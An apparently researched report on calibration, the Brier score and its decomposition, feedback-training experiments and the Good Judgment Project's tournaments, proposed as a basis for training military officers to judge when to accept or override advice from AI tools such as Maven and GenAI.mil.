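# Scored feedback as training for reliance on AI advice: the evidence from forecasting and intelligence analysis

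## Calibration, reliance and the idea of scored training

Military staff officers now work with AI aids, often language models, that give them recommendations or assessments to use in decisions. Officers must either accept this advice or override it with their own judgment. During the 2026 war with Iran, technical staff at U.S. Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo, built a tool that read incoming diplomatic cables and summarized the ones likely to matter to the command, such as those on access to bases or overflight. Another tool took about 15 seconds to give the commander an account of the past 24 hours of movements, including how many ran late. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that this job used to take four or five people hours. If a cable summary shows no new restrictions on tomorrow's flights,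 an officer can plan on that basis or go back to the cables. Checking everything would use up the time the tool saved, but staff who check nothing will adopt the tool's mistakes as their own.

One proposal for teaching officers when to accept AI advice and when to override it comes from forecasting. Forecasters and intelligence analysts have trained themselves to match their confidence to their accuracy by stating probabilities, seeing the outcomes and receiving scores. In a similar exercise for officers, trainers could give each officer many pieces of AI advice, some right and some wrong, record whether the officer accepts or overrides each one, and score those decisions against the correct answers.

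Many officers might need such training. Maven Smart System, the Defense Department's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, combines sensor feeds and intelligence reports on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, language models let its users question that data in plain language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop courses of action (the military term for alternative plans). The Joint Staff, the combatant commands and NATO allies use the system, and the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). For unclassified work, the department runs GenAI.mil, which offers military versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok and by September had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million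 (Fortune, 2026). *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes how the Army Research Laboratory took an experimental planner, COA-GPT, to a large exercise in California, where it generated and compared courses of action. The models behind these tools change quickly. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that Maven had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier, and that its users now had newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok. Officers who had learned where the old model tended to fail would have had to relearn at least some of it.

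### Calibration and discrimination

A single forecast is very hard to judge. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 percent and then loses. The general may have judged badly or had bad luck, and we can't tell which from one battle. The usual remedy is to take all the battles that generals gave a 70 percent chance of winning and check whether they won about 70 percent of them.

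That comparison tests calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated person is 80 percent confident in each of a set of claims, 80 percent of them prove true. Discrimination is the separate skill of telling true claims from false ones. The table shows four imaginary forecasters who judge the same ten claims, five of which are true.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Claims that proved true | Calibration | Discrimination |
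|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | Perfect | None |
| B | 80% for five, 20% for five | 4 of 5, then 1 of 5 | Perfect | Fair |
| C | 100% for five, 0% for five | 4 of 5, then 1 of 5 | Overconfident | Same as B |
| D | 60% for five, 40% for five | 5 of 5, then 0 of 5 | Underconfident | Perfect |

Forecaster A is always well calibrated but never useful. Forecaster C sorts the claims exactly as well as B does but is overconfident. Overconfidence is common. When the national security officials in Friedman's surveys gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 58 percent of the time. Forecaster D knows the answer to every question but expresses little confidence in it.

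### The Brier score

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau proposed a way to put a number on forecasts of this kind. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, saw a large part of the difficulty in their failure to agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now carries Brier's name is, for events that either happen or do not, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If r is the stated probability, y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, and N is the number of forecasts, then

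Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (r − y)²

Lower is better. Suppose an officer makes four forecasts:

- 90 percent that a bridge will carry the vehicles, and it does: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 70 percent that a convoy will arrive on time, and it does not: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
- 20 percent that an enemy battalion will move overnight, and it does not: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04
- 60 percent that a port will stay open, and it does: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

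The four squared gaps add up to 0.70, so the Brier score is 0.70 / 4 = 0.175. Someone who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25, which is a convenient benchmark for a forecaster who claims no knowledge. Most of the officer's score comes from the convoy forecast. Because the formula squares the gap, one confident error outweighs several small ones.

Squaring also has a less obvious purpose. Suppose the officer believes that an event has probability p but reports r. The event happens with probability p and costs (1 − r)², or fails to happen with probability 1 − p and costs r². The expected score is therefore

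p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest, at zero, when r = p, so the officer can expect the best score only by reporting what he or she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if, as here, no other report does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

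Some plausible alternatives to the Brier score don't reward honest reports. If trainers scored the plain gap between r and y, without squaring it, an officer who believed 70 percent would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and a better 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule would train people to exaggerate. The Brier score removes that incentive, but it can't give officers knowledge they lack, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that people will learn from their scores.

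### Splitting the score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score is the sum of three parts, which Siegert (2013) sets out in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To find the parts, one first groups the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error (statisticians say "reliability," although a high value is bad) is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and the share of events in that group that happened. Discrimination, or "resolution," is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share of events that happened overall. Both averages give larger groups more weight. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself, and it depends only on the events. For the four forecasters above, the parts come to this:

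| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

B and D have the same Brier score but need quite different training. D could reach a perfect score by giving more extreme probabilities, but B will improve only by learning to distinguish among the claims that B now rates at 80 percent.

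The uncertainty term matters when trainers compare people who faced different cases. If an event happens 5 percent of the time, a person who always answers 5 percent scores 0.0475. That is far better than any of the four, even though the person shows no discrimination. The same is true of someone who always gives a 95 percent chance that an AI aid is right, if the aid is right that often.

Overconfidence in one part of the scale can also outweigh accurate forecasts in the rest of it. Siegert constructs a forecaster who faces six equally common kinds of event, with true probabilities from 5 to 55 percent. The forecaster states the first five probabilities exactly but gives the sixth kind, whose true probability is 55 percent, a probability of 100 percent. This exaggeration produces a calibration error of about 0.034, against discrimination of about 0.029, so the forecaster does slightly worse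 than someone who knows only that 30 percent of the events happen overall.

Training can improve calibration while leaving discrimination roughly unchanged. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer, before and after practice with an image classifier that was right about 94 percent of the time. A third of them saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were cautious for so accurate a system. Of the two other groups, one saw more certain probabilities and the other saw only classifications. In a later test without the classifier, the first group's calibration error had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041. Its discrimination rose by only 0.010, a gain that the researchers could not reliably distinguish from the changes in the other groups. The first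 group had mostly learned to be less extreme about everything, with no sign that its members had learned which cells deserved more doubt. Such a uniform move towards more or less confidence, without better discrimination between cases, is a bias shift. It was useful here because the novices began with far too much certainty. The study took place in a single online session, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts.

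### Reliance as a judgment about the aid

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, the behavior of acting on an AI aid's advice. An officer may distrust a tool and still act on its output because the deadline leaves no other option. Over-reliance is accepting advice that one should have overridden, and under-reliance is overriding advice that one should have accepted. Appropriate reliance requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Most of what researchers know about it comes from people without relevant expertise, since 20 of the 22 experimental papers in the review used novices.

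By these definitions, frequent use is no evidence of good reliance. One U.S. official told Vincent of ordering subordinates to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The order will increase use, and the official meant it to force people to learn, but they cannot learn from the order alone when to reject the AI's output. The consequences may be serious. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths after the strikes on Iran, in which Maven generated courses of action for American units. To prove this accusation, one would need to know what the system recommended in each case and what the staff did with it.

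Some units have decided by type of task when to use AI. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division gave each staff section its own language-model bots for a demanding exercise in April 2026. It used AI to analyze missions, write orders and process more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days, but chose not to use it to develop courses of action. The commander, Col. Ryan Bell, explained that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space," according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). Such a rule is a coarse form of discrimination and does not help the intelligence officer decide which of the processed reports to check.

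That decision is a probability judgment, even if the officer never puts a number on it. If the officer thinks the aid is right with probability q on a yes-or-no question, accepting its answer carries a 1 − q chance of acting on an error, and overriding it carries a q chance of rejecting a correct answer. If acting on an error is four times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, accepting is the better choice only when q is above 80 percent. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* likewise describes choosing when to defer to a model and when to override it as "itself a probabilistic judgment."

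Calibration and discrimination apply to the officer's beliefs about the aid just as they apply to forecasts. Suppose the aid is right in 85 percent of 400 cases, and the officer knows only that figure. The officer is perfectly calibrated, accepts everything, and acts on all 60 errors. At a loss of four units per error, the total is 240. A second officer can sort the cases into 300 on which the aid is right 95 percent of the time and 100 on which it is right 55 percent of the time. This officer accepts the aid's answers in the first group and overrides them in the second, and so acts on 15 errors and discards 55 correct answers. At a loss of one unit per discarded answer, the total is 115. Both officers have accurate beliefs about the aid's overall record, so the lower loss comes entirely from discrimination, which barely changed in the blood-cell experiment.

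### The training loop

Scored training for reliance would repeat a short sequence many times:

1. **Case.** The trainee receives a situation and a question, for instance which of two ports could unload a convoy sooner.
2. **Advice.** The AI aid gives its answer, perhaps with reasons or a stated confidence.
3. **Decision.** The trainee accepts or overrides the advice, and may also state how likely it is to be right.
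4. **Ground truth.** The trainers establish what was correct, so that they have a record against which to score.
5. **Score.** They compare the decision with the ground truth and turn the comparison into a number.
6. **Feedback.** The trainee learns the right answer after each case (outcome feedback), or learns how his or her confidence has compared with accuracy over many cases (performance feedback).
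7. **Next case.** The trainee meets a new situation, drawn from whatever mix of right and wrong advice the trainers have chosen.

Without the second step, this is close to what decision scientists call calibration training, which Friedman describes as a sequence of assessment, feedback and reassessment. The fourth step is easier for forecasters and survey respondents, however. Friedman asked officials, for example, whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Anyone can look that up, so the officials could have their results as soon as the survey ended. But somebody in the exercise has to rule on whether an untried plan would have worked.

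The feedback loop also needs many trials before its scores are reliable. Siegert simulated forecasters who each made 250 forecasts and found that the estimate of calibration error still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of more than a third of the true value. According to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, measuring one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more trials. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* reports that 32 students at the college used an AI-enabled wargame to test courses of action and completed nine full turns in a day, a fivefold increase. A score at the end of that day would reflect luck as much as skill unless each turn gave each student about a dozen separate pieces of advice to accept or override.

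## What feedback does to probability judgments

Weather forecasters are the usual example of a well-calibrated profession. The U.S. National Weather Service has given the public a percentage chance of rain since 1965, and Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, add racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, and point out that all three groups get timely feedback. These groups also judge the same kind of event repeatedly and commit to each judgment before the outcome is known. A bridge player bids for a number of tricks and learns within minutes whether the bid was sound. By contrast, a doctor who suspects pneumonia may never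 state a probability, and may not see the patient again.

Because these conditions occur together, we can't tell from watching forecasters which of them matters. Training may also play a part. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) reports that meteorology students are trained in calibration, while most medical and clinical psychology programs teach the signs of an illness with little guidance on turning them into a probability. Even frequent, accurate feedback is not always enough. Chess ratings track players' results continuously, yet a study of 3,388 competitive players in 22 countries found persistent overconfidence, according to Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn’t necessarily dent people’s overconfidence*. However, chess ratings score players' games, not their confidence.

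The forecasters' record is also more mixed than its reputation suggests. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked about 7 million American rain forecasts from 2008 and 2009 against what fell. Among the Weather Service's next-day forecasts, only those of 10, 20 and 90 percent matched how often it rained to within the margin expected by chance, although this margin was narrow because there were about 250,000 forecasts. When the service gave a chance between 40 and 80 percent, it rained more often than forecast. The Weather Channel, a private broadcaster, avoided saying 50 percent because it thought viewers would take the number for ignorance, and this made its forecasts worse. Forecasters may know what the data support and still report something else to please an audience. Earlier samples of Weather Service forecasts, examined in *Diagnostic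 verification of probability forecasts*, were relatively well calibrated but somewhat weak in discrimination.

### What a learner can extract from feedback

Stone and Opel separate three types of feedback. A doctor who estimates the chance of pneumonia might receive them in these forms:

- Outcome feedback: this patient did have pneumonia.
- Performance feedback: of the patients to whom you gave an 80 percent chance, 55 percent had pneumonia.
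- Feedback about the task itself, which Stone and Opel call environmental feedback: a high fever is associated with pneumonia.

A single diagnosis reveals very little about a doctor's calibration. The doctor would have to record whether each of their 80 percent estimates proved correct, and a short record can mislead. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten claims an 80 percent chance will see six or fewer of them prove true about one time in eight.

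The doctor can still learn about pneumonia from outcomes, if similar patients keep coming and the doctor notices what those with pneumonia had in common. Baranski and Petrusic gave people feedback after every trial of difficult perceptual tasks and found that their discrimination improved. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites the same researchers as finding that outcome feedback does not improve calibration.

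Performance feedback gives the doctor a tally of how often patients turned out to be ill at each probability the doctor assigned. From it, the doctor learns that the 80% estimates are too high, and roughly by how much, but not which patients are ill. Task feedback teaches the doctor a sign that helps tell which patients are ill, but not how much confidence to place in it.

### The classic training experiments

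*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes the most intensive of the early experiments. In each of 11 sessions, subjects answered 200 general knowledge questions with two possible answers and stated the probability that they had chosen the right one. After each session they received a calibration graph and several scores, which an experimenter discussed with them for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, with almost all of the gain coming after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the subjects had used probabilities quite well from the start.

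Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) took the speed of this gain as a clue to what people had learned. Subjects could already tell, with some success, which of their answers were right, but the probabilities they gave were too high. They could correct this with a simple adjustment, which they learned by reviewing their own results once.

A follow-up for the U.S. Office of Naval Research supports this reading. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 questions to 15 of the people they had trained three months to a year earlier, and to 12 untrained people. The trained group had a calibration error of 0.0055, compared with 0.0118 for the untrained group. Trained people claimed certainty for only 10 percent of their answers and got 96 percent of those right, while untrained people claimed it for 22 percent and got 85 percent right.

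The researchers also divided the questions into an easy half and a hard half. Subjects got 81 percent of the easy ones right and 58 percent of the hard ones, so their confidence should have dropped by about 23 points between the two. On average, confidence dropped only 37 percent as much as accuracy among untrained people and 30 percent as much among trained people, a difference too small to count as real. The trained people had learned to lower their confidence but were no better at sensing which questions were hard, and they were underconfident on the easy half. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff admit that the lower confidence may simply have suited this test, which was about as difficult as the training.

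Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared several types of feedback. Their subjects forecast football games, 55 in each of four sessions, and received feedback before each of the last three. Outcome feedback had very little effect. Calibration feedback improved calibration, again in one step, this time between the second and third sessions. Some subjects received feedback on their discrimination, which showed them how poorly they separated winners from losers but gave them no information about football. It improved their forecasts little more than outcome feedback did.

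Stone and Opel then tested both performance feedback and task feedback on the same material. They showed 100 slides of artworks, half easy and half hard, to 84 students with no background in art history, and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. Then 29 of the students received their own calibration graph and two to five minutes of personal advice, mainly to avoid unwarranted extreme probabilities. Another 30 heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period and practiced on 20 slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers, so a negative figure means underconfidence.

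| Group | Overconfidence, hard slides | Discrimination, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Discrimination, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 0.188 → 0.106 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.042 → −0.022 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Art history lecture | 0.176 → 0.184 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.041 → 0.112 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| No training | 0.188 → 0.168 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.049 → 0.023 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

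Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not change discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides, where the students' accuracy rose from 57 to 71 percent. It also made students more overconfident on the easy slides, presumably because they knew they had learned something and overestimated how much. The evidence is weaker for the easy slides than for the hard ones, because the untrained students also improved on the easy slides. Neither the drop in overconfidence after performance feedback nor the gain in discrimination after the lecture was clearly larger there than the untrained students' improvement.

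Performance feedback improved calibration by making students less overconfident, but only the lecture taught students more about the art. On the hard slides, feedback improved the average Brier score from 0.293 to 0.259, which was still slightly worse than the 0.25 students would have got by always answering 50 percent. The lecture improved the average from 0.287 to 0.233.

The same would probably be true of an officer's beliefs about an AI aid. If officers see how often the advice they trusted proved right, they can learn to accept more or less of it. To learn which advice to reject, they need to know what errors the aid tends to make, such as leaving out the date a restriction starts when it summarizes a cable. The art students' results suggest that officers taught about these errors may then be too sure of their ability to spot them.

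### Automatic scores

In the experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and by Stone and Opel, an experimenter sat down with each subject. Doing this for a large staff would be expensive, so researchers have looked for training that runs without a teacher. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested such training on 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another. Participants chose which of two cities had the larger population and stated their confidence. One group learned after each answer whether it was right, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got right. Another group also received a score after each answer and, after each block, their overall over- or underconfidence. Neither kind of training improved calibration compared with a control group in either experiment.

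The scores came from the Practical scoring rule, a version of the logarithmic rule that its designers modified to make it more intuitive. Under the plain logarithmic rule, a person with confidence p in an answer scores log p if it is correct and log(1 − p) if it is wrong. This rule is proper, like the Brier score, but it penalizes confident errors more severely. The penalty for an error is twice as large at 99 percent confidence as at 90 percent, but only about a fifth larger under the Brier score.

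Even a proper score is hard to learn from when it arrives one answer at a time, because it rewards honesty only on average. Suppose someone is right 70 percent of the time but always claims 90 percent. This exaggeration worsens their Brier score by an average of 0.04 per answer. But on every correct answer, claiming 90 percent gets a better score than the honest 70 percent would have (0.01 instead of 0.09). It would take about 84 answers to distinguish the average penalty from luck by two standard errors, and the learner would also have to work out what the honest claim would have scored. This can't fully explain Martin and Mandel's result, though, because the figures at the end of each block showed people directly whether they were overconfident.

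Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) report somewhat better results in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. They ran a college football forecasting tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts each over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the app's more challenging training reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The exercises were general and included no football instruction, so the students had applied what they learned to a new topic, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants had managed only in part. But the effect was small, and it came from a comparison of students matched statistically on their characteristics. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

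### Learning from an AI's uncertainty

Novices in the blood-cell experiment learned instead from a classifier's probabilities. Before seeing the classifier, the 300 participants judged 100 cells and learned the true type after each one. Every 50 cells, they also saw their chance of winning a bonus, which depended on their Brier score. During this phase they were right about 70 percent of the time, yet nearly half of their answers were either 10 percent or lower or 90 percent or higher. They then judged another 100 cells and saw the classifier's probability after each one instead of the true type. In the final test they saw neither.

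The group that had seen the classifier's original, cautious probabilities became better calibrated, but its improvement was far from complete. The calibration error of the other two groups hardly changed. On the curve that *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* fits to the answers, when a typical member of the first group called a cell 90 percent likely to be a blast, it was a blast about 68 percent of the time at first and about 77 percent of the time in the final test.

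The more certain display described the classifier much more accurately, with a calibration error of 0.005 against 0.036 for the cautious display. But a well-calibrated system that is right 94 percent of the time has to give probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent on most images, and to a novice these look almost the same as outcome feedback. The cautious display showed novices a level of doubt closer to what their own accuracy justified. By the same logic, it would be a bad example for people who are already too cautious, though the experiment did not test this.

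The researchers tested whether the novices had learned which cells deserved more doubt. They estimated how much each person overstated probabilities overall and corrected all of that person's answers accordingly. This correction would undo the effect of simply moving every answer towards 50 percent, but if someone had learned which cells were difficult, their corrected answers would separate the cells better than before. The corrected answers improved only very slightly, and no more in the groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw plain classifications.

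### Why the results conflict

A shortage of practice does not explain why some training failed. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects made nearly all their gains in the first 200 of 2,200 questions. Stone and Opel's students needed one graph based on 100 slides, and Benson and Önkal's forecasters improved after 110 forecasts. But practice can be too short. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 residents each diagnosed 12 cases. Feedback did not improve their calibration, and those who received it were more underconfident about the diagnoses they had got right.

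Some evidence also suggests that long training can do more than shift bias. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, two groups practiced a perceptual task for eight sessions, one with feedback on its calibration and the other with feedback on its accuracy. The calibration feedback strengthened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy, even on a memory task they hadn't practiced. If this holds for slower and more complicated judgments, it would be more encouraging for reliance training than anything in the classic experiments.

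Instruction is a more promising explanation. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff discussed the results with every subject, and Stone and Opel had each student repeat the advice back to the experimenter. Training with feedback was also associated with lower overconfidence among forecasters in geopolitical tournaments, discussed in the next section. Martin and Mandel's participants received numbers without coaching. However, the app and the cautious classifier both worked without a teacher. Learners may need something concrete to copy or follow, such as a graph, a rule about extreme answers or examples of sensible probabilities, and a bare figure for overconfidence may be too abstract to act on. Testing the effect of instruction would require giving two groups the same scores and coaching only one of them.

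Task difficulty matters because people adjust their confidence too little when questions get harder or easier. Stone and Opel estimate that confidence matches accuracy when people get about 77 percent of questions right. People tend to be overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on very easy ones. This helps explain some contradictory results in the research on outcome feedback that Stone and Opel review. In one experiment, people who had just failed five practice questions that looked easy lost their overconfidence and even became slightly underconfident. In another, feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel conclude that outcome feedback improves calibration to the extent that people can tell from it how well they are doing. A run of surprising failures makes this clear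 to them, but officers who practice with an AI aid that is nearly always right would have few such surprises.

Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain Martin and Mandel's result. In an earlier experiment of theirs, people got about 69 percent of such city comparisons right, and overconfidence is common on questions that hard. More than half of the questions in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up also asked which of two places had more people, and the untrained group was overconfident by about 6 points overall. But Kelly and Mandel, who used Martin and Mandel's earlier experiment to prepare their own questions, found that the intelligence analysts they sent through a commercial course were underconfident about city comparisons beforehand and more so afterwards. Martin and Mandel's participants may have had little overconfidence to begin with.

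Feedback can also correct underconfidence. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, people without feedback underestimated their own memory, while those who received feedback had no significant bias. Practice alone may account for part of this improvement. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, participants underestimated themselves by an average of 14.5 points at the start and 6.3 at the end, and the bias shrank significantly even in the group that received no feedback.

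Trainers therefore need to know which way each person errs before they give advice. In their follow-up, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested eight experts who had worked on research into probability judgment, including themselves. All of them knew that people tend to be overconfident, yet every one was underconfident. They got 75 percent of the questions right with an average confidence of 68 percent, and their calibration was no better than that of the untrained group.

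## Probability training in geopolitical forecasting tournaments

Most laboratory subjects judge facts that someone could look up, and their training lasts hours or weeks. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a far larger test, using questions about future events. Five university-based research groups recruited forecasters and sent IARPA daily probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012. The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, did so much better than the other four groups that IARPA stopped funding the others after the second year.

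The research group AI Impacts reports that the project beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. These margins are for the project's combined forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, attribute the win to training, teams and prediction markets, elite groups of top forecasters, and algorithms that combined everyone's probabilities. Training alone had a much smaller effect, which the project could measure because it assigned people to training at random.

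### How the experiment worked

The first year began with 2,246 participants, of whom about 650 traded in prediction markets. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project randomly divided the others into nine groups, which combined three training conditions (none, scenario training or probability training) with three ways of working. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts, and some exchanged articles and arguments in online teams of up to 25. In the second year, the project kept only probability training and compared individuals with somewhat smaller teams. It also put the top 2 percent of first-year forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams of their own.

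Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and people could revise their forecasts until a question closed. The project used Brier's original score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the result for every possible outcome. On a yes-no question, this gives twice the score of the version that counts only one outcome, so someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.50 instead of 0.25. Each person's score on a question was the average of their daily scores over the days they had a forecast in place.

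### What the module taught

Both kinds of first-year training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. Probability training covered base rates, averaging, statistical models and common biases. The project later merged the two, and from the third year it arranged the advice under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, in a module that took no more than an hour:

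- C: find comparison classes, meaning similar past situations, and check how often the event occurred in them.
- H: hunt for the right information.
- A: adjust forecasts when new evidence justifies it.
- M: use mathematical and statistical models where they help.
- P: carry out a post-mortem after a question closes.
- S: select the right questions to answer (in the fourth year, select how much effort to spend on each).
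- K: know the power players and what they want.
- N: learn the norms and procedures of the institutions involved.
- O: look for other perspectives.
- W: allow for wildcards, such as accidents.

One question in 2011 was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian within four months. The project's best forecasters started with an estimate of about 20 percent, roughly the share of past four-month periods in which this had happened. An officer could likewise ask how often an AI aid has been wrong when summarizing similar cables.

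In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used to explain each forecast. AI Impacts notes that comparison classes were the only principle significantly linked to better scores. The three principles about politics (K, N and W) showed no such link as a group. Forecasters who cited post-mortems scored worse, probably because people mostly write post-mortems after a bad forecast. Since people chose which principles to apply and when, these comparisons can't show which parts of the module caused the improvement.

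### The size of the gains

The project repeated the training experiment every year. Among people who worked alone, those with probability training had an average Brier score 10 percent better than untrained people in the first year, and 12, 6 and 7 percent better in the next three years. In the second year, the average was 0.34 for trained people and 0.39 for untrained people. Scenario training gave almost the same advantage in the first year (11 percent), although Mellers and colleagues, who also counted people in teams, found probability training more effective.

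Their scores from the first year show the effects of training and teams separately, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| First-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

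Training improved individuals' forecasts by 0.04 in the first week. Forecasts improved much more over time, with untrained individuals gaining 0.13 between the first week and the last. In the second year, the benefit of training was statistically clear only in the middle period, and trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week (0.40 against 0.38). Untrained people who worked alone were much less accurate than everyone else that year, which suggests that training and teamwork partly substitute for each other.

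Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined calibration in 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. They measured each person's confidence as the probability that person gave to the outcome they considered most likely.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
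| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Overall, forecasters were overconfident by 2 to 3 points, and training and teams together reduced this to about 1. Training worked mostly by lowering confidence, while teams mostly improved accuracy. The differences are so small that only the untrained individuals clearly differ from the two trained groups. Even they did well compared with earlier research, where overconfidence averaged about 9 points.

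Forecasters were well calibrated on average but overconfident at the top of the scale. When they said they were 100 percent certain, they were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when they said 95 percent. Their certain forecasts were least reliable soon after a question opened. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise on a question were also a poor guide to their accuracy.

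Unlike performance feedback in Stone and Opel's experiment, the tournament training improved discrimination as well as calibration. In both years, Mellers and colleagues found much stronger evidence of improvement in discrimination than in calibration. This is surprising because the module did not cover particular countries or leaders in the first two years.

### Less noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in *Bias, Information, Noise*, which divides a forecaster's errors into three sources. Bias is a consistent tendency to rate events as too likely or too unlikely, partial information is a lack of relevant evidence, and noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. They fitted this model to the tournament data and concluded that all three of the project's methods, even the training designed to correct biases, worked mainly by reducing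 noise. Commoncog quotes Satopää as saying, at an earlier stage of the work, that only teams had reduced bias.

This is consistent with the drop in overconfidence, because noise can make a person overconfident. Satopää and colleagues imagine a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the chance of two heads. One forecaster learns the result of the first toss and says 50 percent after a head and 0 after a tail. A noisier forecaster hears two results, without realizing that one comes from an unrelated coin, and says 100 percent after two heads and 0 otherwise. The noisier forecaster's average forecast is 25 percent, which is the true chance of two heads, so the forecasts are unbiased in this sense. But two heads come up only half the time when this forecaster says 100 percent, and one time in six when the forecaster says 0.

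The effect on the parts of the Brier score (in its simpler yes-no form) is large. The forecaster who knows only the first toss has a calibration error of 0 and a discrimination of 0.063. The noisy forecaster has as much real information, but a calibration error of 0.083 and a discrimination of 0.021. Learning to ignore the irrelevant coin would therefore improve both measures without any new knowledge of the tosses.

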